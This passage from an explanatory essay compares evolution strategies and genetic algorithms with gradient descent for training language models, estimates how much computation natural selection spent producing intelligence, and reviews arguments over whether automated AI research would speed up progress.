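Even so, 274,000 is only a twelfth of the number of parameters. A rough estimate was good enough partly because the gradients used in gradient descent are themselves noisy. The true gradients from two different batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39%. Zhang and colleagues still concluded that the extra computation is not worthwhile when the exact gradient is available.

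### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

Fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained model for a particular task. When the only feedback is whether an answer is right, the usual gradient-based method is GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO uses backpropagation to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every parameter of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per update. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The evolution strategy beat GRPO on all seven models. It raised average accuracy by 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO, and usually matched GRPO's accuracy with less than a fifth as many scored answers.

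An evolution strategy also uses less computation than GRPO for each scored answer. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives formulas in which GRPO uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token, including a backward pass and a run of a reference model, while an evolution strategy uses 2. For the same number of answers, Qiu and colleagues' method therefore needed a quarter of GRPO's computation.

A replication did not confirm the large advantage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO on two models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by about four points or less. Both studies tested the same two models on Countdown, and the table gives the models' accuracy in per cent, using Qiu and colleagues' best GRPO result for each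 model.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The evolution strategy's results differ much less between the studies than GRPO's do. GRPO is sensitive to its settings, so the evolution strategy probably beat a poorly performing version of it in Qiu and colleagues' study, even though they tuned GRPO separately for each model.

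Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also report the computation. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, again with 30 copies. The evolution strategy outperformed GRPO on three tasks after 100 updates and on all four after 300. But it had used about 3.7 times GRPO's computation after 100 updates and 11 times after 300, or 0.6 to 1.0 orders of magnitude more.

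One practical reason to accept such a penalty is that training without backpropagation takes less memory. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, estimate that training a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 600 gigabytes with backpropagation and 60 without. The memory saved can be used to generate more answers at once. In a Countdown test on one GPU, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, generated 1,024 answers in parallel with an evolution strategy but only 64 with GRPO. In the same time, the evolution strategy reached 35% accuracy and GRPO reached 23%.

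Thirty copies are surprisingly few to guide billions of parameters, and the pretrained starting point probably explains why they are enough. *Neural Thickets* finds that parameter settings that do well on particular tasks are common near those of a pretrained model, so a random change has a fair chance of helping. Hoy and colleagues found that the evolution strategy moved the parameters about 90 times as far as GRPO, and that most of this movement was a random walk in directions that didn't affect performance on the task. Models partway between the two solutions generally worked about as well as either.

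The random walk can harm a model's other abilities, though. After fine-tuning on the four tasks in turn, Hoy and colleagues' model scored 73.8% on a test of general knowledge, down from 77.5%, while the GRPO-trained model's score rose slightly. Abdi and colleagues saw an older skill keep getting worse even after the new one had stopped improving. An evolution strategy can therefore match GRPO on the task it is scored on and still produce a worse model overall. However, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that an evolution strategy keeps a wider range of correct answers when the model gets several attempts at a question, whereas GRPO can narrow the range.

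### Training language models from random parameters

Thirty copies are far too few when training starts without a pretrained model. Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical by simplifying the random noise added to each copy's parameters. If a layer's parameters form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, the noise for each copy normally takes 16.8 million random numbers. Their method, EGGROLL, needs only 8,192, because it draws one column and one row of 4,096 numbers and multiplies them together to fill the grid. The copies can then share most of their calculations, which makes training over a hundred times faster for networks with a billion parameters.

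The noise in each copy is much less varied, but the average over many copies can still change the grid in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that for a layer of this width, the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance of the estimate. The shortcut therefore saves computation on each copy but does not reduce the number of copies needed.

Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from random parameters, with populations of up to 1,048,576. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data at each step. The evolution strategy used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. With a population of two, it did far worse.

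This comparison mixes the effect of the search method with differences between the networks. The evolved one was a recurrent network that used only 8-bit integers, and the gradient-trained one was a standard transformer. The transformer was also trained with a very simple version of gradient descent, on only 16 sequences of text per step. With 180 times as much computation, engineers would normally train a larger network on more text and expect a much lower error.

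GPU-hours probably also understate the penalty, since such small batches leave most of a graphics chip idle. If each copy read one sequence per update, the evolution strategy ran the network about 65,000 times for every sequence in the batch, while gradient descent did the equivalent of three runs. The evolution strategy would then have used about 20,000 times as much computation, or 4.3 orders of magnitude more, assuming the two networks take a similar amount of arithmetic to run.

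Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, explain why the penalty should grow with the network. The squared error of the estimate, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, is about:

number of parameters ÷ number of random directions tested

To keep this constant, a network ten times as large needs ten times as many directions, and each run takes ten times as much computation. A step therefore takes 100 times as much computation, compared with ten times for backpropagation.

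Chaubard and colleagues trained language models with about 8.4 million parameters using a close relative of the evolution strategy. With 64 directions per step, the squared error of the gradient estimate was about 130,000 times the squared length of the gradient. Testing 1,024 directions made each step more accurate but left time for fewer steps, and the model's final error was the same, at 2.00 nats per byte. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Splitting the model into two smaller networks, each trained separately on its own share of the text, lowered the final error to 1.76. Their version of EGGROLL reached a final error of 2.21 with similar compute, about 150 GPU-hours. The whole study took about 80,000 GPU-hours, even though the models were ten thousand times smaller than large commercial ones.

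*EA4LLM* (2025) reports that an evolution strategy with a population of 30 steadily reduced the pretraining loss of models with up to 32 billion parameters. This shows that the updates contain some useful information, but not that the method can train such a model to a competitive level with a reasonable amount of compute.

### Where gradient-free search comes closest

The next table gives the computation used by each gradient-free method, divided by that of the gradient-based method it was compared with. Negative orders of magnitude mean that the gradient-free method used less.

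| Experiment | Starting parameters | Computation ratio | Orders of magnitude | Result of the gradient-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, genetic algorithm (Such and colleagues) | Random | 0.2 to 0.25 | −0.7 to −0.6 | Roughly equal |
| Countdown (Qiu and colleagues) | Pretrained | About 0.25 | −0.6 | Better, but probably against a weak rival |
| Atari, evolution strategy (Salimans and colleagues) | Random | About 1 | 0 | Better on 23 games, worse on 28 |
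| Mathematics and reasoning (Abdi and colleagues) | Pretrained | About 1 | 0 | Worse in 7 of 8 comparisons |
| Four language tasks (Hoy and colleagues) | Pretrained | 3.7 to 11 | 0.6 to 1.0 | Better on most or all tasks |
| Predicting text (Sarkar and colleagues) | Random | 180 in GPU-hours | 2.3 | Better, with a different network |
| Digits, 10,000 copies (Zhang and colleagues) | Random | 3,300 | 3.5 | Worse |
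| Digits, 274,000 copies (Zhang and colleagues) | Random | 91,000 | 5.0 | Roughly equal, as a prediction |

Gradient-free search performs about as well as gradient-based training when the reward is sparse, as in a game or a mathematics problem with one score at the end. This is mainly because gradient-based methods lose much of their advantage there. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that sparse rewards can make gradient-free search harder too. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, small changes to the parameters may leave every copy of the model with the same score, and the update then contains no information. Training with such scores fails below a minimum population size, but with a more detailed score, a population of any size works for the same total budget.

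Starting from a pretrained model reduces the penalty even more clearly. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) used 16 copies to refine a pretrained model, whereas Sarkar and colleagues used a million to train one from scratch. But the ratios in the table leave out the computation that gradient descent had already used for pretraining.

The penalty for training without gradients is largest when a network starts from random parameters and every training example has a right answer. Training a large language model from scratch meets both conditions, but nobody has measured the penalty at that scale. The largest reliable figure from these experiments, five orders of magnitude, comes from a network with 3.3 million parameters.

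### How the algorithms differ from natural selection

Researchers gave every algorithm in the table a fixed goal and a score with unusually little noise. For example, Such and colleagues made each generation's ten best networks play 30 more games before choosing the champion. Natural selection acts on much noisier scores, since an animal lives only once.

Evolution also had to produce the brains that learned, whereas people designed the networks in these experiments. Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy was unreliable until they changed how the network processed its inputs. Before that, many of the randomly altered networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, so the search had almost no differences in behavior to choose between.

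Other differences favour natural selection. The genetic algorithm on Atari had no sexual recombination, and its mutations altered connections directly rather than the rules for growing them. Unlike animals, its networks did not learn as they played. Such and colleagues expect recombination and growth rules to improve genetic algorithms, but did not test either.

Rewarding progress towards a fixed goal can also hinder a search. In a maze built by Such and colleagues, heading straight for the exit leads into a dead end. When rewarded for progress towards the exit, a genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy and two gradient-based methods all got stuck. A genetic algorithm rewarded only for new behaviour found the way out. Natural selection has no fixed goal either, but it doesn't reward novelty for its own sake.

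## What the gap says about search efficiency

Getting from the compute gap to a claim about search efficiency takes four premises:

1. Evolution took about 10^41 FLOP to produce human intelligence.
2. Training a leading AI model takes about 10^27 FLOP.
3. The model's abilities are comparable to a person's.
4. The difference in computation comes from the search method.

If all four claims are true, gradient descent is about 10^14 times as efficient as natural selection. Evolution's total may be wrong by several orders of magnitude and GPT-6 Astra's by a factor of a few, but neither error is likely to close the gap. The claims that the results are comparable and that the search method explains the difference are much less well supported than these totals.

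### Whether the results are comparable

In 2020, Cotra thought her framework implied that the models of the day should be well below mice in capability and somewhat above bees, and she saw nothing obviously wrong with that. This ranking is hard to check because a bee and a language model have almost no tasks in common. With just under a million neurons, a honeybee flies, finds its way home, recognises flowers and feeds itself, none of which a language model can do unaided. Language models write software and translate between dozens of languages.

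Animals also heal and reproduce. These abilities depend mostly on cells other than neurons, so Cotra's total excludes the computation behind them. But selection could act on brains only in bodies that grew, healed and reproduced, so these abilities are part of what evolution achieved.

Animals run on very little energy too, though this advantage is smaller than it looks. At the efficiency of a large cluster of H100 chips, running Llama 3.1 405B at a human reading pace would take about 8 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. (Serving a single reader would take more, because chips are efficient only when they handle many requests at once.)

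Comparing one ability at a time is fairer. Cotra's examples are recognising objects and controlling movement, which natural selection strongly favoured in animals. By 2020, networks had made substantial progress on both with vastly less computation than evolution used. The image-recognition network that Carlsmith used as an example took about 10^19 FLOP to train. If only a millionth of evolution's computation went toward recognising objects, that is still 10^35 FLOP, or 10^16 times as much. The network's task was easier, though, because it sorted photographs into categories that people had chosen and learned from examples that people had labelled.

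Nobody knows what share of evolution's computation went toward intelligence, but it was probably small. Nematodes account for most of Cotra's total, and *C. elegans* still has only 302 neurons. The human branch contributed very little. At the pre-agricultural rate of 10^22 FLOP/s, the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees come to:

10^22 FLOP/s × 2×10^14 seconds = 2×10^36 FLOP

This estimate is a fifty-thousandth of Cotra's total, and it is probably too high, because early members of the human branch had smaller brains. It is still two billion times GPT-6 Astra's training compute. But this stage of evolution started from an ape's brain, while training started from random parameters.

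A rough guess can extend the calculation back to the first neurons, 600 million years ago. If the species ancestral to humans had a billion members at any time, each with 10^8 neurons (about as many as a mouse) at 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, they would have performed 2×10^37 FLOP over that period, about 1/5,000 of the total for all animals. The other animals still mattered as the ancestors' food, predators and rivals, but an engineer might be able to replace most of them with something simpler.

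### How natural selection wastes computation

Even within a single species, natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Cotra points out that the size of a population depends on how many animals its habitat can support, and that populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. If a species has 10^15 worms and a useful mutation occurs once in a billion births, the mutation arises a million times in every generation. Most new mutations, even useful ones, die out by chance, so a breeder might want a few hundred copies, but the rest add almost nothing. Large populations do help when progress depends on a very rare mutation.

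Cotra's other example is noise. An animal with a slightly better brain may still drown or starve. The number of lives needed to detect an advantage is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the variation in number of offspring that the advantage explains. If differences in brains explain 1% of that variation, selection needs about a hundred times as many lives as it would with a perfect test, and if they explain 0.01%, about ten thousand times as many. Engineers could design less noisy tests of the behaviour they want.

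Shulman and Bostrom add that much of selection's power goes into traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites. Each improvement in the host favours parasites that can get around it, so hosts have to keep evolving just to stay as well protected as they were. Biologists call this a Red Queen's race. Cotra's total includes no operations for immune systems, but parasites still waste neural computation. When an infection kills an animal, the weeks or years of computation in its brain have contributed almost nothing to selection for better brains.

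Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. This probably wastes little neural computation, because an embryo that dies before its brain develops performs hardly any. A more serious weakness may be that selection makes no use of similarities between mutations. A breeder who saw that ten changes to one group of genes had all damaged the brain would stop changing those genes, but mutations keep occurring in them.

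Evolution can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. The octopus eye doesn't have this flaw, but a vertebrate can't get from one design to the other through a series of useful steps. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could avoid some of these traps by trying more unusual variants, or by setting intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

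These inefficiencies can compound. If intelligence brings little benefit in a particular environment, a mutation that improves it spreads slowly, which delays later mutations that build on it.

Still, natural selection is far better than random guessing. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 possible DNA sequences as long as the human genome, so trying them at random would have been hopeless.

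Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether avoiding these inefficiencies would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 5 would reduce Cotra's total to 10^36 FLOP, a billion times GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Saving 10 would reduce it to 10^31 FLOP, ten thousand times Astra's. Saving 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, which a human brain performs in ten seconds, and it is hard to believe that so short a search could produce a brain. But their range also covered very detailed simulations of neurons, for which the total is 3×10^51 FLOP, and saving 25 orders of magnitude there would leave 3×10^26 FLOP, close to the compute used in the largest training runs.

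If running the search better could by itself cut the computation by 14 orders of magnitude, a well-run evolutionary search would need no more computation than GPT-6 Astra's training did. The gap would then be evidence that natural evolution was an inefficient search, but not that gradient descent is better than selection.

### Dividing up the fourteen orders of magnitude

The computation that engineers avoided can be divided among four causes. The first is evolution's wasted effort, which a careful engineer could avoid while still using only scores. The second is the use of gradients, which replace the scores with slopes. The third is human design, which covers the choice of network, training method and goal. The fourth is inherited data, the human text that the model learns from.

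In the experiments that trained networks both ways, gradients saved between nothing and five orders of magnitude. In theory they could save as many as 11 for a network with 10^11 parameters. For human design, a threefold improvement each year since GPT-1 in 2018 would come to:

3^8 ≈ 6,600

That is nearly four orders of magnitude, though some of it may come from better data. The figure also leaves out everything researchers knew before 2018. No one has measured how much compute human text saves in training general-purpose models, and the saving could be anywhere from a few orders of magnitude to more than ten.

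The next table shows four ways to divide the gap, in orders of magnitude. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and each column adds up to 14.

| Source of the saving | Mostly waste | Large role for gradients | Large role for design | Large role for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradients | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Human design | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Inherited data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

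The evidence so far doesn't rule out any of these columns. Gradients make training 100,000 times more efficient in one column, ten times more efficient in two others, and no more efficient in the column where waste dominates. The gap of 10^14 is therefore compatible with very different estimates of how much gradient descent improves efficiency.

The causes also depend on one another, so even perfect measurements might not give a single way to divide the gap among them. Gradients help most when every example has a right answer, and human text supplies one for every token. Suppose that gradients alone would save one order of magnitude, text alone would save three, and both together would save eight. It would be equally correct to add text first and credit it with three orders and gradients with five, or to add gradients first and credit them with one and text with seven.

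The gap also changes if the model lacks some human abilities. If it would take 10^30 FLOP to train a model that could do everything a person does, the gap would be only 11 orders of magnitude. It would also shrink if a model needed more computation to learn skills that are missing from human text.

### Evolution's total as a ceiling

Evolution's total is much safer to use as a ceiling, as Cotra did. She gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would need more computation than that, and could see a case for 25% but not for 50% or more.

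Besides the waste that engineers could avoid, she considered what a training run of 10^41 FLOP would allow. It could train a network more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on far more data than existing trends suggested it would need. Hardly any experts had thought seriously about a run of that size, so she doubted that anyone could be confident it would fail.

The ceiling holds if engineers, with everything they have inherited, can search at least as well as natural selection, whatever the reason training takes less computation than evolution did. That condition could be true in every column of the table, including the one where gradients contribute nothing to the gap. But anyone who claims that gradient descent is 10^14 times more efficient than natural selection has to show that waste, design and text contributed nothing to the gap.

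The ceiling could still be too low. Earth may have been unusually lucky, and a rerun of evolution would also need computation to simulate the environment. Cotra also mentions that training might keep getting stuck at poor solutions however much computation it has. The success of larger models since 2020 makes this less likely, at least for the abilities they have gained.

Evolution's total is no longer needed as a limit for abilities that models already have. GPT-6 Astra can write software, so training a model to write software at its level takes at most about 10^27 FLOP, given human text. Evolution's total is more informative about abilities that models lack, such as learning a new trade from as little experience as a person needs. It suggests that some finite amount of computation would probably be enough for those abilities. It doesn't indicate when models might gain them, because 10^41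 FLOP is far beyond what engineers could supply. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required even more computation than that.

### The gap as a reply to Allen

If a search without understanding had taken 10^41 FLOP, Allen and Greaves would have been right in practice that AI must wait for a science of cognition. Computing would have to become 10^14 times cheaper for that much computation to cost what GPT-6 Astra's training did. Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012 that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that rate, the drop in cost would take about 94 years.

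About 10^27 FLOP was enough to train models that write software and prove theorems, and engineers did not have to wait for anyone to explain how people do these things. Search without full understanding can therefore succeed with a feasible amount of compute, and Allen and Greaves were wrong to treat the science of cognition as a requirement for every kind of advanced AI.

The evolutionary comparison adds less to this reply than it once did. Shulman and Bostrom noticed a risk of circularity in arguing that engineers can match evolution. To accept the argument, readers need some other reason to think that engineers can search as well as nature did, but if they are already confident that programmers will find clever enough methods, they don't need the evidence from evolution. In 2012 there was little other evidence that engineers could search that well. Trained models now provide it directly,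 and would even if nobody had estimated evolution's computation.

Allen's complexity brake could still apply to later improvements. Engineers have already used much of the available human text, and some skills have few written examples. A method that makes one stage feasible may not help with the next. More encouragingly, a human lifetime involves about 10^24 FLOP of computation, so a learner with the right starting point can manage with a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. But evolution produced that starting point, and engineers may not be able to copy it without understanding much more about the brain.

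### Whether improvement will speed up

Some people expect progress to accelerate once AI systems do the research themselves. The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that such rapid growth would follow. He considers the hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence.

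Chalmers argued that a small advantage in design ability can produce a large improvement in the result. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, does not show that the pattern will last. The same objection applies to the compute gap, because a single ratio between two past totals doesn't show whether the next tenfold saving will be easier or harder to find than the last.

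Thorstad thinks further discoveries will usually be harder, because researchers make the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so companies had to increase their research effort enormously. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AIs doing research would face it too.

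A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process would become only ten times faster. Factories and power stations take time to build, and chip designers are reaching limits set by the size of atoms.

Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and Go ratings. Transistor counts on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. On the usual chess scale, every 400 points gained multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds.

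The best reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas get harder to find and asks whether the research workforce can grow even faster. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, the doublings might take 12, 18 and 27 months. But if AI systems do the research and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many of them, each doubling takes only three-quarters as long as the last:

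1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75

The doublings then take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, so in theory infinitely many of them fit into four years. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, progress would slow down despite the extra researchers. Thorstad knows that defenders include diminishing returns in their models, but he objects that they have not shown that growth in research would outpace those diminishing returns for long enough.

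Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI tried to measure which effect is stronger in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They define the returns to research, r, so that doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and the loop fizzles out if it is below. In one calculation they use continuous growth rates of 1.1 a year for software efficiency (a tripling), 1.3 for OpenAI's computing and 0.85 for its staff. Giving computing two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, yields:

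r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is almost exactly at the threshold. Ho and Whitfill's estimates based on the number of published papers have central values above 1 but are very uncertain. All these figures assume that more AI researchers can make up for a lack of chips. For the case where experiments need computing as well as ideas and the supply of chips stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill cut the returns to about a third, which puts every estimate below 1. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to find out how much chips limit progress.

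But the supply of chips need not stay fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include AI's effect on other research and on the money available to pay for it. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and greater chip production about 80%. These figures are judgements, but they answer Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, because improvement in one area can relieve a shortage in another.

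The time each round of improvement takes is a harder limit to overcome. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example where successive doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, the sixth would have to take less than three months, about as long as a large training run. Engineers could shorten the runs or make improvements that don't need a new one, but both approaches have limits.

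A shorter burst of progress would avoid most of these objections. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one could happen even if Thorstad is right that the growth would not last.
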